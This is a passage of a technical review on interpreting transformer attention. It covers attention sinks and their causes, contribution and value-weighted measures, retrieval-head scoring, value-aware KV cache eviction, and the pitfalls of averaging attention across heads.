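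*A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) confirms that the massive activations come first, appearing abruptly in a single layer, and that the sinks appear in the next layer. From then on, the first token's vector in Qwen3-4B, which has no special token to mark the start of a text, points in nearly the same direction across inputs.

A head with a larger dimension has more room to keep the sink's key apart from the other keys. Sun and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models with different head dimensions and measured the sink ratio, the share of heads with a strong sink. It rose from 4.1% at a dimension of 8 to 46.0% at 128.

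They also showed that massive activations are not essential for sinks. Adding a second normalisation step after each block cut the largest activation from 3,818 to 520 but left the sink ratio at 44.7%. Replacing normalisation with a function that squashes each coordinate separately cut the largest activation to 153, and the sink ratio rose to 61.0%. These models single out the first token in other ways. The chain of steps explains how a sink forms in standard models, but not why a sink is useful.

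### Why models learn sinks

The most common explanation is based on the softmax, which makes each row of weights add up to 1. A head therefore has to attend to something even when it has nothing useful to retrieve. If it attends to a token whose value vector is close to zero, it adds almost nothing to the residual stream. On this view, a sink lets a head perform a "no-op".

In *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers*, Fu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) found that the first token's value vectors are close to zero in several standard models, and that setting them to exactly zero barely affected performance. The strongest evidence comes from giving heads another way to output almost nothing. Qiu and colleagues multiplied each head's output by a gate, a number between 0 and 1 that the model computes from the current position's vector. Attention to the first token fell from 46.7% to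 4.8%.

Sun and colleagues got a similar result with one gate per head. The sink ratio fell from 46.0% to 6.4%, and the model predicted text equally well. Gates that had a fixed value, or that depended only on the position or the original token, left the ratio between 31% and 44%. The ability to switch a head on and off according to the context therefore replaces the sink, as the no-op explanation predicts.

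Rizwan and colleagues changed the training objective instead, using tiny models of about a million parameters that had to retrieve a value from a sequence of symbols. When the models also had to predict the next symbol at every position, 31.6% of their attention went to the first position. When they were trained only on the final answer, 4.9% did. This fits the no-op explanation, since far fewer queries have to produce a useful output when only the final answer counts. But the 31.6% is an average of three runs that gave 46%, 9% and 41%, and the models were only slightly better at the task than picking any value in the sequence at random. Gating made no clear difference in these models. Their gates stayed mostly open, averaging 0.69 compared with 0.12 in Qiu and colleagues' model, so the heads had not learned to switch off.

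A second explanation, from *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025), is that sinks slow the mixing of information between positions. Attention does this mixing repeatedly across the network, which makes the vectors at different positions more alike. Lee (2025), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers*, compares this to stirring many colours of paint until only one remains. If a head would otherwise add an average of the text to every position, putting 90% of its attention on a sink with a value near zero cuts what it adds to about a tenth.

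The paper supports the argument with theorems about two kinds of collapse. In rank collapse, the vectors at all positions become alike as the number of layers grows. In representational collapse, the model loses information about the last tokens of a long text. The paper proves that rank collapse implies representational collapse and derives bounds on how much one token can influence another.

The brake and no-op explanations are compatible, because a head that adds nothing also mixes nothing. Training on longer contexts might distinguish them, since a head then has more to mix and a brake should matter more. Sun and colleagues found little change in the sink ratio when they raised the maximum training length from 256 to 4,096 tokens (42.1% and 46.0%). When they kept the maximum at 4,096 but trained only on predictions made after position 1,024, the ratio fell to 13.0%, and after position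 2,048 it fell to 1.2%. They conclude that sinks mainly help heads concentrate on nearby text by absorbing attention that would otherwise go to distant tokens. These results count against the simplest version of the brake explanation, although leaving out the early predictions changes more about training than the amount of mixing.

The third explanation reverses cause and effect, treating sinks as a by-product of representations that have already collapsed. Once the first token has a massive activation, one direction dominates the model's vectors, which produces a constant key that attracts attention. The timing in Shi and colleagues' study fits this explanation. They also masked some coordinates of the attention input to make the first token's direction less rigid. This weakened the sinks without removing them, and a fine-tuned Qwen3-4B's accuracy on a set of science questions rose from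 86.7% to 87.5%.

Li and colleagues tested the idea by training models with 152 million parameters in which a normalisation step rescales each head's output before it reaches the output matrix. The sinks largely disappeared, and the models learned faster. The effective rank, which measures how many dimensions the model's vectors use, rose from 344 to 446 on average. But this experiment doesn't distinguish between the two explanations. Rescaling also stops a head from making its output small by attending to a token with a small value, so a sink would no longer work as a no-op. Replacing the softmax with a function whose weights needn't add up to 1 also suppressed the sinks, as both explanations would predict.

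Sun and colleagues' models have sinks but no massive activations, which is harder to reconcile with the third explanation. Collapse around a massive activation may be how sinks usually form, but they can form without it. The no-op explanation has the best experimental support as a reason for having sinks, while the causal mask explains why the first token is a convenient place for one. Different heads may still use sinks differently. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026) notes that sinks that look alike can come from different computations, and Rizwan and colleagues mention a proposal that some sinks store information for later use.

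### Gates and learned sinks

Some recent models have a built-in way to switch off a head, which changes how to read their attention patterns. Qwen3-Next uses gates like those that Qiu and colleagues tested. OpenAI's GPT-OSS instead adds a learned number b for each head to the denominator of the softmax:

Aᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / (exp(b) + Σₘ exp(sᵢₘ))

The extra term works like a sink with a value of zero, but it isn't a token. The weights on the real tokens now add up to less than 1, and the rest goes to the learned sink. If the exponentials of a row's scores add up to 5 and exp(b) is 15, the real tokens together get 25% of the attention. A program that assumes every row adds up to 1 will compute the wrong entropy for such a model.

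In a gated model, each row still adds up to 1 and usually has no large sink. The pattern looks easier to interpret, but a head can have a sharp, plausible pattern while its gate is almost closed. You can identify an idle head by its large weight on the sink in an ordinary model, but you have to check the gates in a gated one. An average of the patterns alone therefore counts idle and active heads equally.

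Rizwan and colleagues report that 69 of the 93 layers in Kimi K3, an open model with a context window of a million tokens, use linear attention, which keeps a fixed-size memory and computes no softmax weights. Only the other 24 layers have the usual attention patterns, and those layers are gated.

### What sinks do to summaries

Sinks distort shares because the attention a sink receives is counted toward whichever part of the prompt comes first. Suppose a prompt consists of 100 tokens of instructions followed by a document of 900 tokens. At the last position, a head with no preference for either part gives 60% of its attention to the first token and spreads the rest evenly. The instructions get 64% of the attention and the document 36%. If the document comes first, the instructions get 4% and the document 96%.

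Entropy has the opposite problem, because a sink makes an unfocused head look focused. If a head gives 90% of its attention to the first token and spreads the rest evenly over 999 others, its entropy is 1.02. The exponential of that is 2.8, so the head appears to attend to about three positions. In general, if a is the sink's share, the entropy of the row is

H = −a log a − (1 − a) log(1 − a) + (1 − a) H_rest

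where H_rest is the entropy of the other weights after rescaling them to add up to 1. When a is close to 1, H_rest hardly affects the result, even though it is the part that describes how the head attends to the text.

In a distance profile, a sink can appear as a peak at an arbitrary distance. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (Dangal and Shakya, 2026) reports the average weight at distances of 5 to 100 tokens in several small models, taken over all layers and heads and 30 random query positions in each text. In GPT-2, the average fell from 0.0184 at distance 5 to 0.0017 at distance 95, then jumped to 0.0156 at distance 100. The average at distance 100 was 3.7 times as high as at distance 5 in LLaMA-3.2-1B, and 2.6 times as high in OPT-1.3B.

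The high average attention to tokens 100 places back is a result of the study's sampling method. That position was sometimes the start of the text, so the average included the sink. If the first token gets 60% of the attention, it would have to be the target in only about one case in 15 to produce the LLaMA figure. Dangal and Shakya excluded this distance from their analysis. All three models also show a small, unexplained rise between distances 80 and 95, which might come from other positions near the start.

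Attention at long distances is closer to even than Dangal and Shakya's comparison suggests. They compare the average weights at distance 80, which are between 0.0011 and 0.0021, with the 1/80 = 0.0125 that they say an even split would give. But the weight under an even split depends on how many positions the query can see, not on the distance. For the last query in a text of 512 tokens, an even split gives each position a weight of 0.002. Dangal and Shakya do acknowledge that the softmax causes part of the decline with distance.

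Text length creates a similar ambiguity for the sink itself. In Rizwan and colleagues' standard model, the first position's share of attention fell from 31.6% at 96 tokens to 12.6% at 768 tokens, but rose from about 30 times to 97 times an even split. They regard the ratio as the better measure and conclude that the sink gets worse with length. However, this ratio would rise even if the sink's advantage over the other tokens stayed the same. For example, a single head might give the sink 31.6% of its attention at 96 tokens, which is 30 times an even split. If the sink kept the same ratio to the average weight of the other tokens, it would get 42 times an even split at 768 tokens. Part of the measured increase is therefore also arithmetic.

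### Dropping the sink and renormalising

A common remedy is to delete the sink's column and rescale the remaining weights in each row to sum to 1. This shows how a head distributes attention among the other positions, but hides what share of its total attention they received.

| | Sink | "Aunt" | "Sally" | "visiting" | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head A | 0.90 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
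| Head B | 0.10 | 0.54 | 0.27 | 0.09 | 1.13 |
| Either head without the sink | – | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.90 |

The two heads become identical. If the sink's value vector is zero, however, Fu and colleagues show that the head's output is

outputᵢ = (1 − Aᵢ,sink) · W_O Σⱼ Ãᵢⱼ vⱼ

where Ã stands for the renormalised weights and the sum leaves out the sink. The factor in front works like a gate. It is 0.1 for head A and 0.9 for head B, so with the same value vectors and output matrix, head B writes nine times as much. (Real sinks usually have small values rather than zero ones, so the formula is approximate.)

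A cache that evicts the sink makes this change inside the model. *MomentKV* (2026) explains that eviction methods renormalise attention over the tokens they keep, so the evicted tokens' share moves to the others. For head A, evicting the sink would multiply the output by ten. Xiao and colleagues, who named the attention sink, found that a model's prediction error rose by orders of magnitude once the first few tokens dropped out of a sliding cache. Keeping four of them restored its performance. H2O's bias towards early positions is therefore harmless at the very start of a text, because a cache should keep those tokens anyway.

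Renormalising also gives rows that attend mostly to the sink too much influence over an average. Suppose one query gives 98% of its attention to the sink and 2% to "the", and another gives 10% to the sink and 90% to "Sally". Renormalising each row and then averaging gives "the" and "Sally" 50% each. Averaging first, then removing the sink and rescaling, gives them 2% and 98%, which is closer to what the head passes on. The average sink share, 54% here, should still be reported with those figures, because without it a head that attends mostly to the sink looks the same as one that rarely does.

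## Does a large attention weight mean a large contribution?

A head can put most of its weight on a sink and still write almost nothing, and a large weight can have a small effect at any other position too. For each position j, the head at position i writes Aᵢⱼṽⱼ, where ṽⱼ = W_O vⱼ is the projected value. This contribution depends on the length and direction of ṽⱼ as well as on the weight Aᵢⱼ.

Suppose a head gives one position a weight of 0.8 and another a weight of 0.2, and their projected values are perpendicular, with lengths 0.1 and 2. The head adds a vector of length 0.08 for the first position and one of length 0.4 for the second. The squared length of their sum is 0.0064 + 0.16 = 0.1664. The first position gets 80% of the attention but accounts for only 0.0064 of this total, or less than 4%.

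### Counting the length of the value

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, proposed multiplying each weight by the length of the projected value vector. Later papers call this value-weighted attention. In the example, the products are 0.08 and 0.4, so the first position's share falls from 80% to 17%.

Kobayashi and colleagues applied the measure to BERT, using 992 passages from Wikipedia. Earlier work had found that changing the large weights on BERT's separator token hardly affects the model's predictions. Kobayashi and colleagues found that the separator's projected values are short, and that they tend to be shorter where the weight is larger (a rank correlation of −0.69). For ordinary words, weight and length were almost unrelated (−0.06).

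Rarer words also had longer projected values. The rank correlation between a word's frequency rank and the length of its projected value was 0.75, compared with only 0.06 between frequency rank and attention weight. Common words therefore contribute less in BERT mainly because their projected values are shorter, which an attention plot doesn't show.

Their other test used a German-to-English translation model, where attention can indicate which German word each English word corresponds to. In the best layer, picking the German word with the largest weight gave an error rate of 47.7%, and value-weighted attention reduced this to 41.4%. Pairing each row of attention with the English word the model had just read, instead of the one it was about to write, reduced the error rates much more, to 29.8% and 25.0% respectively.

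### Counting the direction as well

The lengths of weighted value vectors can't show whether two of them reinforce or cancel each other. *Contribution Weights* (Cunningham and Cirone, 2026) therefore measures the component of each weighted value vector along the direction of the head's output.

The output is oᵢ = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼṽⱼ. Taking the dot product of both sides with oᵢ gives

‖oᵢ‖² = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ (oᵢ · ṽⱼ)

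Dividing by ‖oᵢ‖² splits the number 1 into one share per position. A dot product is the product of two lengths and the cosine of the angle between the vectors, so each share is

cᵢⱼ = Aᵢⱼ × (‖ṽⱼ‖ / ‖oᵢ‖) × cos(oᵢ, ṽⱼ)

The contribution weight is attention weight × relative length × cosine. Like attention weights, the contribution weights in a row add up to 1, but a position whose value points against the output gets a negative weight, and other weights can then exceed 1. The table compares the perpendicular example with a case where the two values point in opposite directions.

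| Case | Attention weight | Projected value | Weighted value | Value-weighted share | Contribution weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perpendicular | 0.8 | (0.1, 0) | (0.08, 0) | 17% | 0.04 |
| | 0.2 | (0, 2) | (0, 0.4) | 83% | 0.96 |
| Opposed | 0.6 | (−0.5, 0) | (−0.3, 0) | 27% | −0.6 |
| | 0.4 | (2, 0) | (0.8, 0) | 73% | 1.6 |

In the opposed case, the output is (0.5, 0). The position with the most attention reduces the output's length from 0.8 to 0.5, but you can't see this from either its attention weight or its value-weighted share.

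Contribution weights need care when the weighted values nearly cancel, because dividing by the small output makes the weights large. If two weighted values are 0.5 and −0.45 along the same line, they sum to 0.05, so their contribution weights are 10 and −9. A few rows like this can dominate an average even though the head's output in them is close to zero.

Cunningham and Cirone also define a version for a whole layer, which replaces the head's output with the sum of all the heads' outputs. The shares then add up to 1 across all heads and positions in the layer, so a head with a small output gets small shares.

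### Removing the tokens that seem to matter

To compare the measures, Cunningham and Cirone removed tokens from four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters: Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-7B. They used text from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. For each head, they averaged a measure over all the queries that could attend to a token, a kind of column mean. They then set the projected values of the highest- or lowest-ranked tokens to zero in every layer and recorded the change in perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts text worse. If a measure is good, removing the top tokens should raise perplexity a lot and removing the bottom ones should raise it very little.

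The absolute values of the layer-wide contribution weights did best. Value-weighted attention divided by the length of the layer's output came second, plain value-weighted attention third, and raw attention weights last. Accounting for direction helped most, while dividing by the output's length helped only slightly. Llama-3.1-8B also kept its normal accuracy on several question-answering tasks with more tokens removed when the tokens were selected by contribution weight.

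These comparisons excluded attention sinks from removal. When sinks could be removed, removing the tokens with the most attention made the models collapse immediately, while removing those with the largest contribution weights degraded them more gradually. Cunningham and Cirone count this against attention weights, because attention weights rank sinks as the most important tokens. But in this test, the best measure is the one whose top-ranked tokens do the most damage when removed, and by that standard attention weights would win. The ranking of the four measures therefore holds for ordinary tokens, but a sink's small contribution to the output is a poor guide to how much the model depends on it.

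A regression on Llama-3.1-8B shows the same division. The table gives the share of variance in contribution weights (R²) that each product of factors explains on FineWeb-Edu.

| Predictor | First token | Other tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 0.079 | 0.449 |
| Attention weight × relative length | 0.157 | 0.579 |
| Attention weight × cosine | 0.611 | 0.834 |
| Relative length × cosine | 0.725 | 0.021 |

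The attention weight is the best single factor for ordinary tokens, but it explains less than half of the variance for them and almost none for the first token.

### Sinks that oppose the other tokens

In the same model, the first token received 70.8% of the attention on average but accounted for only 14.2% of the output. Its short value vectors explain much of this gap, as in BERT. Cunningham and Cirone found that the vectors' direction also contributes. The first token's projected value had an average cosine of about −0.2 with the other tokens' values, compared with about +0.2 among the other tokens' values.

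They suggest that this opposition cancels a drift. A head that should be idle still gives small weights to hundreds of tokens, and because the tokens' values share a direction, their small contributions add up to a drift in that direction. Suppose the other tokens' average value has length 1, and the sink's value has length 0.2 and a cosine of −0.2 with that average. If the sink gets 90% of the attention, the other tokens add 0.1 in their shared direction and the sink subtracts 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.036, which cancels about a third of the drift. At 96%, the other tokens add 0.040 and the sink subtracts 0.038, so the drift almost disappears.

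The head's output is therefore shortest when the sink gets somewhat less than all of the attention, an effect we miss if we treat the sink as a simple gate. In this example, the output has a minimum length of 0.185 when the sink gets 93% of the attention, compared with 0.2 at 100%. The difference is small here, but Cunningham and Cirone plotted a Llama head whose output was shortest at sink weights well below 100%.

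It is less certain whether the opposition affects the model's predictions. When Cunningham and Cirone shrank the first token's values towards zero in layers 2 to 30 of Llama, perplexity rose steadily. But Fu, Zeng and colleagues saw almost no effect from setting them to zero. Both results can be right if the rise is small. Cunningham and Cirone also report that removing the sink's value turns the outputs of nearly idle heads towards the other tokens' shared direction. The algebra almost guarantees this, because without the sink the output is a positively weighted sum of the other tokens' values.

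### Retrieval heads and what they write

A token can account for most of a head's output without moving the model towards the right answer. This matters for retrieval heads, which find relevant information in a long text and pass it on. Researchers usually look for them with needle-in-a-haystack tests, hiding a short statement (the needle) in a long, unrelated text and asking the model about it. In *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* (2026), masking the 87 retrieval heads detected in OLMo-2 cut the model's recall of a five-character passphrase from 100% to 0%. Masking 87 other heads chosen at random had no effect.

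A widely used test from Wu and colleagues (2025) checks where a head's largest weight falls as the model generates each token of its answer. The head gets credit if that position is inside the needle and contains the token that the model is generating. The test works for copying, but many answers require an inference. A head might attend to "Eiffel Tower" and write "Yuki", the name of the person the question asks for, and it would get no credit because the two tokens differ.

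Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026), in *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*, rank heads by how much they write towards the answer. A model predicts the next token by comparing its final residual stream vector with a learned vector for every token in the vocabulary, and the resulting dot products are called logits. If u is the vector for the correct answer, the contribution of position j through one head is

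φⱼ = Aⱼ (u · ṽⱼ)

The head's logit-contribution score is the total of φ over the needle minus the total over the rest of the text, with the second total scaled down to the needle's length. Suppose a needle of 12 tokens contributes 4.7 and the other 2,988 tokens contribute 58.3. Scaling the second total by 12/2,988 gives 0.23, so the head scores about 4.5. Without the subtraction, a head that pushes towards a common word from every part of the text would look like a retrieval head.

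Gema and colleagues tested the ranking on NoLiMa, a benchmark whose questions share few words with the needle. They disabled the top heads by replacing their queries with an average query, then scored the answers with ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap with the correct answer on a scale from 0 to 1. The table shows the results for Qwen3-8B on 800 questions they did not use to select the heads.

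| Ranking | ROUGE-L after disabling 50 heads |
|---|---|
| No heads disabled | 0.401 |
| Logit contribution | 0.000 |
| Attention only, with the same subtraction | 0.148 |
| Wu and colleagues' test, on copying tasks | 0.292 |
| Wu and colleagues' test, on NoLiMa | 0.337 |

Disabling random heads left the result between 0.358 and 0.402. As a control, the attention-only ranking replaces φⱼ with the attention weight Aⱼ and leaves everything else unchanged. The drop from 0.292 to 0.148 required no information about values, so about half of the advantage over the older test comes from comparing the needle with the rest of the text.

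The benefit of including the values also varied between models. It was large in Qwen3-32B (0.077 compared with 0.346) and present in Gemma-3-12B, but the two rankings did about equally well in Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3.1-32B. In Gemma-3-27B, attention alone did better. Disabling 20 heads chosen by attention alone lowered ROUGE-L to 0.118, while disabling 20 chosen by logit contribution left it at 0.369.

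One possible reason is that φ measures only a head's direct effect on the final prediction, although later layers can amplify, cancel or transform the head's output. Gema and colleagues tried correcting for this in Gemma-3-27B with a learned linear approximation of the later layers. The correction closed much of the gap when they disabled many heads, but it made the ranking of the very top heads worse, so the reversal remains unexplained.

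### Is the test circular?

The method selects heads that push towards the correct answer, so disabling them might lower that answer's logit whether or not they retrieve anything. To address this, Gema and colleagues disabled 50 of the heads with the most negative scores, which they describe as also pushing strongly towards the answer, but from outside the needle. This did no more damage than disabling random heads.

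This reply is incomplete, because a head can also get a negative score by pushing the output away from the answer when it reads the needle. Disabling such a head should help the model, which could hide the harm from disabling the others. Other results are better evidence against the objection. The top heads in the attention-only ranking, which never uses the answer's vector, were also important. The heads selected on NoLiMa also mattered on other long-text tasks. Disabling them in Qwen3-8B cut accuracy on MuSiQue, which requires combining facts from several paragraphs, from 0.55 to 0.08. The model still recalled well-known facts and did simple arithmetic about as well as before, so it could still produce answers that didn't depend on the text.

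The experiment disables heads by replacing every query with an average. This removes each query's specific match with the keys but keeps any preference that all queries share, such as attention to a sink, so the head still writes something. The experiment therefore tests whether the model needs these heads' attention to depend on the query, although the heads were selected by a ranking based on what they write.

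*When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) describes a more basic mistake, which is zeroing part of the attention layer's output after the output matrix has mixed the heads. This doesn't isolate any one head. The paper also recommends comparing the chosen heads with matched controls on new data, and its own controls include heads from the same layers as the chosen ones. Gema and colleagues used new data, but they drew their random heads from all layers, while their top-ranked heads in the Qwen models were mostly in layers near the end of the network.

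Single heads are harder to rank than groups. Gema and colleagues also ran the models on prompts with the needle removed or scrambled, restoring one head's original activation at a time. Of the ten heads that helped most, only two were also in the top ten by logit contribution in Qwen3-8B, and three in Gemma-3-12B. Gema and colleagues therefore treat the top heads as collectively important.

### Heads that point and heads that write

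In *Heads That Write, Not Just Point*, Park, Yu and colleagues (2026) separate a head's attention from its output in models that read text and images. They gave four models several pictures and a question about one of the pictures. A "pointer" head puts the most attention on the right picture. To find "writer" heads, they trained a small network on each head's output to pick out the right picture from 1,200 candidates.

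The 100 best pointers and the 100 best writers had 35 to 47 heads in common, depending on the model. Each model has 1,152 heads, so chance alone would produce an overlap of about 9. The two abilities are therefore related but far from identical.

Park and colleagues then set heads' outputs to zero while the models answered questions about other collections of pictures. Removing heads on both lists reduced accuracy most consistently. Removing heads that were only pointers had a smaller and less consistent effect, and removing heads that were only writers hardly differed from removing random ones. A model does not necessarily use the information that a trained network can find in a head's output.

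They conclude that image retrieval depends on heads that do both. The comparison doesn't fully establish this, because heads on both lists may also point more accurately than heads on only one. Comparing groups matched for pointing accuracy would separate the two explanations.

### When the weights are enough

Contribution weights equal attention weights if every projected value has the same dot product with the output. The same factor then multiplies every attention weight, and it must be 1 because both sets of weights add up to 1.

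Gema and colleagues prove a similar result for logit contributions. If the projected values all have the same component in the answer's direction, the logit-contribution score is a constant times the difference in attention between the needle and the rest of the text. But the head's total push towards the answer is then the same wherever it attends, so the attention weights correctly divide up the contribution without affecting its total size.

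When a head copies tokens literally, its attention weight can indicate its contribution. Suppose the head writes the vector of whichever token it attends to, different tokens' vectors are nearly perpendicular, and one position gets most of the weight. The head's contribution to the answer's logit is then roughly proportional to its weight on the answer token. Under these conditions, Gema and colleagues show that Wu and colleagues' test and the logit-contribution score agree on which heads retrieve the answer. The two measures no longer agree when the answer requires an inference, as in NoLiMa. The top head in Wu and colleagues' test scored 0.97 on copying tasks and only 0.03 on NoLiMa.

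Weights can also be enough when the aim is to extract information from a model rather than explain its output. Park and colleagues used a single pointer head's attention to choose the relevant picture from ten. This method was right 79% to 84% of the time, compared with 57% to 75% for three models built to match text with images.

### Do values help to decide what to evict?

Cache eviction raises a slightly different question, because it also rescales the remaining weights. If a cache evicts a token with weight A and value v, the head's output changes from o to (o − Av)/(1 − A). Goel, Park and colleagues (2025), in *CAOTE*, use the size of this change to choose which token to evict:

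change = A/(1 − A) × ‖o − v‖

Evicting a token that contributes little can still change the output a lot, because its weight goes to the remaining tokens. In the perpendicular example at the start, the position with 80% of the attention has a short value and contributes only 4% of the output. Evicting it would give the other position all the weight and change the output from (0.08, 0.4) to (0, 2), a change of 1.6. Evicting the other position, which contributes 96%, would change the output by only 0.4. If a token's value equals the output, evicting it changes nothing, even if its weight is large.

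Goel, Park and colleagues added this formula to three attention-based methods and tested them on Llama and Qwen models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. It improved the average results of all three on a set of long-text tasks, with the largest gains, over 30%, for H2O. A version that takes less computation replaces the head's output in the formula with the plain average of the values. This version worked about as well, and was the best option for the Llama models when combined with SnapKV, so it is evidently not essential to calculate the immediate change in a head's output exactly.

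Other experiments found smaller and less consistent gains. In *When Does Value-Aware KV Eviction Help?*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) changed only how SnapKV ranks tokens, replacing its attention-based ranking with one that uses a similar formula for blocks of tokens. They tested 16 tasks on three models, keeping 5% or 10% of the cache, for a total of 96 combinations.

In 62 of these, SnapKV did worse than the full cache, so a better ranking could recover some of the loss. Adding values helped in 72.6% of them and raised the group's average by 0.54 percentage points. In the other 34, where SnapKV already matched or beat the full cache, adding values helped in only 32.4% and lowered the average by 0.44 points.

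Part of this contrast comes from how the groups were formed. If SnapKV does badly on a task by chance, both the full cache and any alternative ranking look better by comparison. Zhang and colleagues checked this by using half the examples to form the groups and the other half to measure the effect. The rates moved closer together, to about 64% and 40%, and the average effects shrank to +0.32 and −0.20 points.

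Adding values doesn't always help, even where SnapKV loses information. Some tasks need several linked pieces of evidence, such as the fields of a record. On these tasks, adding values helped in only 42.9% of the combinations where SnapKV trailed the full cache, and it lowered the average across them by 0.59 points. Ranking blocks separately can keep one piece of evidence but discard another that the model needs with it.

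Adding values also can't fully correct attention measured from the wrong queries. H2O, whose column totals favour early positions, scored 24.8 points below SnapKV in the same tests, a gap far larger than any average gain from adding values. H2O's main problem is which queries it counts, and a value-aware ranking still uses those queries to identify the tokens that will matter for later text.

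## What is lost when heads are averaged together?

A contribution weight usually describes one head, and a layer has dozens of heads. The quickest way to summarize a layer in a single pattern is to average its heads' patterns entry by entry. But the average doesn't show which head attended to which position, and the layer's output depends on that.

### What a layer adds up

Let M_h be the OV circuit of head h, the product of its output and value matrices. The heads' outputs add up, so a layer with H heads writes

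outputᵢ = Σ_h M_h Σⱼ Aʰᵢⱼ xⱼ

Each head has its own pattern Aʰ and its own matrix M_h. As with queries and keys earlier, each can be split into a mean and a deviation. Let Ā be the head average and M̄ the mean OV circuit, so that Aʰ = Ā + Dʰ and M_h = M̄ + N_h. The deviations add up to zero over the heads, and multiplying out gives

outputᵢ = H · M̄ Σⱼ Āᵢⱼ xⱼ + Σ_h N_h Σⱼ Dʰᵢⱼ xⱼ

The head average determines only the first term. The second term appears when heads that attend differently also write differently. It disappears on a text where all the heads have the same pattern, but it disappears for every possible set of patterns only if all the heads share a single OV circuit. If two heads have different OV circuits, swapping their patterns leaves the average unchanged but generally changes the output. Grouped-query attention doesn't meet this condition, because heads in a group share their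 values but each has its own block of the output matrix.

Suppose that for each unit of attention to "Sally", head 1 adds 1 unit in some direction and head 2 subtracts 1 unit in the same direction. Both heads send the rest of their attention to a sink whose value vector is zero.

| Case | Head 1's weight on "Sally" | Head 2's weight on "Sally" | Head average | Net output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both attend | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
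| Mostly head 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Mostly head 2 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | −0.8 |

The case with the largest average has no effect, and the two cases with the same average have opposite effects. For example, the average over the concordance and discordance heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku could stay the same while the model's answer changed from "yes" to "no".

All this applies to averages within one layer. Averages over the whole model are even harder to justify, because the outputs of heads in earlier layers affect the inputs of heads in later layers, so their effects do not simply add.

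### One vote per head

Every row of every pattern adds up to 1, so a head that contributes little to the output counts as much in the average as one that contributes a lot. Suppose one head in a layer of 32 gives "Sally" an attention weight of 0.9, while the other 31 attend only to the sink. The head average for "Sally" is 0.028. Averaged over all 1,664 heads of Muse Glimmer 30B, the same head would contribute about 0.0005, which is the weight each token in a 2,000-token text would get if attention were split evenly.

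Averaging is still a common default. The multi-head attention module in PyTorch, a widely used neural network library, averages attention weights across heads when it returns them, unless the programmer sets average_attn_weights to False.

An average over heads can give more weight to those that attend most to the relevant part of the input. Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision–Language Models*, tested whether those heads matter most. They asked ten models to name the main object in a picture, and blocked the flow of image information through chosen heads by replacing the image's keys and values with average ones. Blocking a single head did little, perhaps because other heads compensated. In 80% of cases in LLaVA-1.5-7B, no head accounted for more than 5% of the change in the answer's logit.

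They therefore blocked many random groups of heads and fitted a linear regression that predicts the logit from the set of heads left intact. The regression explained more than 77% of the variance on average in every model, and its coefficients estimate how much each head matters. These coefficients did not correlate significantly with how much the heads attended to the image. In the LLaVA models, many heads in early layers attended strongly to the image but were unimportant.

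When Kim, Kang and colleagues applied the same method to image tokens, attention was a fair guide to which tokens mattered, though it had been a poor guide to which heads did. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, an image token's importance had a correlation of 0.70 with its weight in a combined attention map.

### Learning a coefficient for each head

If attention can't show which heads to trust, interventions might. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, developed a method called Attribution with Attention for finding the parts of a prompt that influenced a response. It divides the prompt into pieces, which can be tokens, sentences or whole passages, and gives each piece s a score:

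score(s) = Σ_h θ_h a_h(s)

Here h runs over all the heads in all the layers, and a_h(s) is head h's total weight on the tokens of s, averaged over the tokens of the response. The coefficient θ_h is a learned number that stays the same for every prompt. Equal coefficients give the same ranking as the plain average, and training starts from there:

1. Take a prompt and the model's response to it. Remove each piece of the prompt with probability 1/2, by masking it from attention in every layer and head.
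2. Measure the probability p that the model now gives to its original response, and convert it to log(p/(1 − p)), which can take any value.
3. Add up the scores of the pieces that remain.
4. Repeat this for 32 random removals, and adjust the coefficients so that the sums in step 3 correlate as strongly as possible with the values in step 2.

Training on 2,000 examples takes about 64,000 runs of the model. After that, scoring a new response requires only its attention weights. Even if the software has to recompute them, scoring takes less than half as long as one run of the model.

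In the layer's sum over heads, the method replaces each head's OV circuit with a single number. This is enough to ignore an idle head or weight one head more than another, but not to describe a head whose effect depends on what it attends to. For example, a head might make the response more likely when it attends to a name and less likely when it attends to a date.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues used two tests. The top-k drop is the fall in the log-probability of the response after removing the k pieces with the highest scores. If removing the top five cuts the probability from 0.5 to 0.05, the drop is ln 10, or about 2.3. A method can do well on this test by finding the few most important pieces, even if it scores the rest badly. The linear datamodeling score also tests the scores of the other pieces, by removing random sets of pieces and computing the rank correlation between the summed scores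 of those that remain and the probability of the response.

| Pieces kept | Sum of scores | Probability of the response |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 4 | 0.50 |
| A | 3 | 0.30 |
| B and C | 1 | 0.35 |

The scores rank the first case correctly but swap the other two, which gives a rank correlation of 0.5.

The learned coefficients were tested on two tasks. The first was to attribute responses to a supplied text, with Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini summarising news articles and answering questions from three other datasets. The second was to attribute a final answer to the model's own intermediate reasoning, using DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-7B on a reading comprehension dataset and a set of opinion questions. On both, the learned coefficients consistently beat the plain average. They did about as well as a much slower method that runs dozens of ablations or more for every response and fits a separate coefficient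 for each piece of text.

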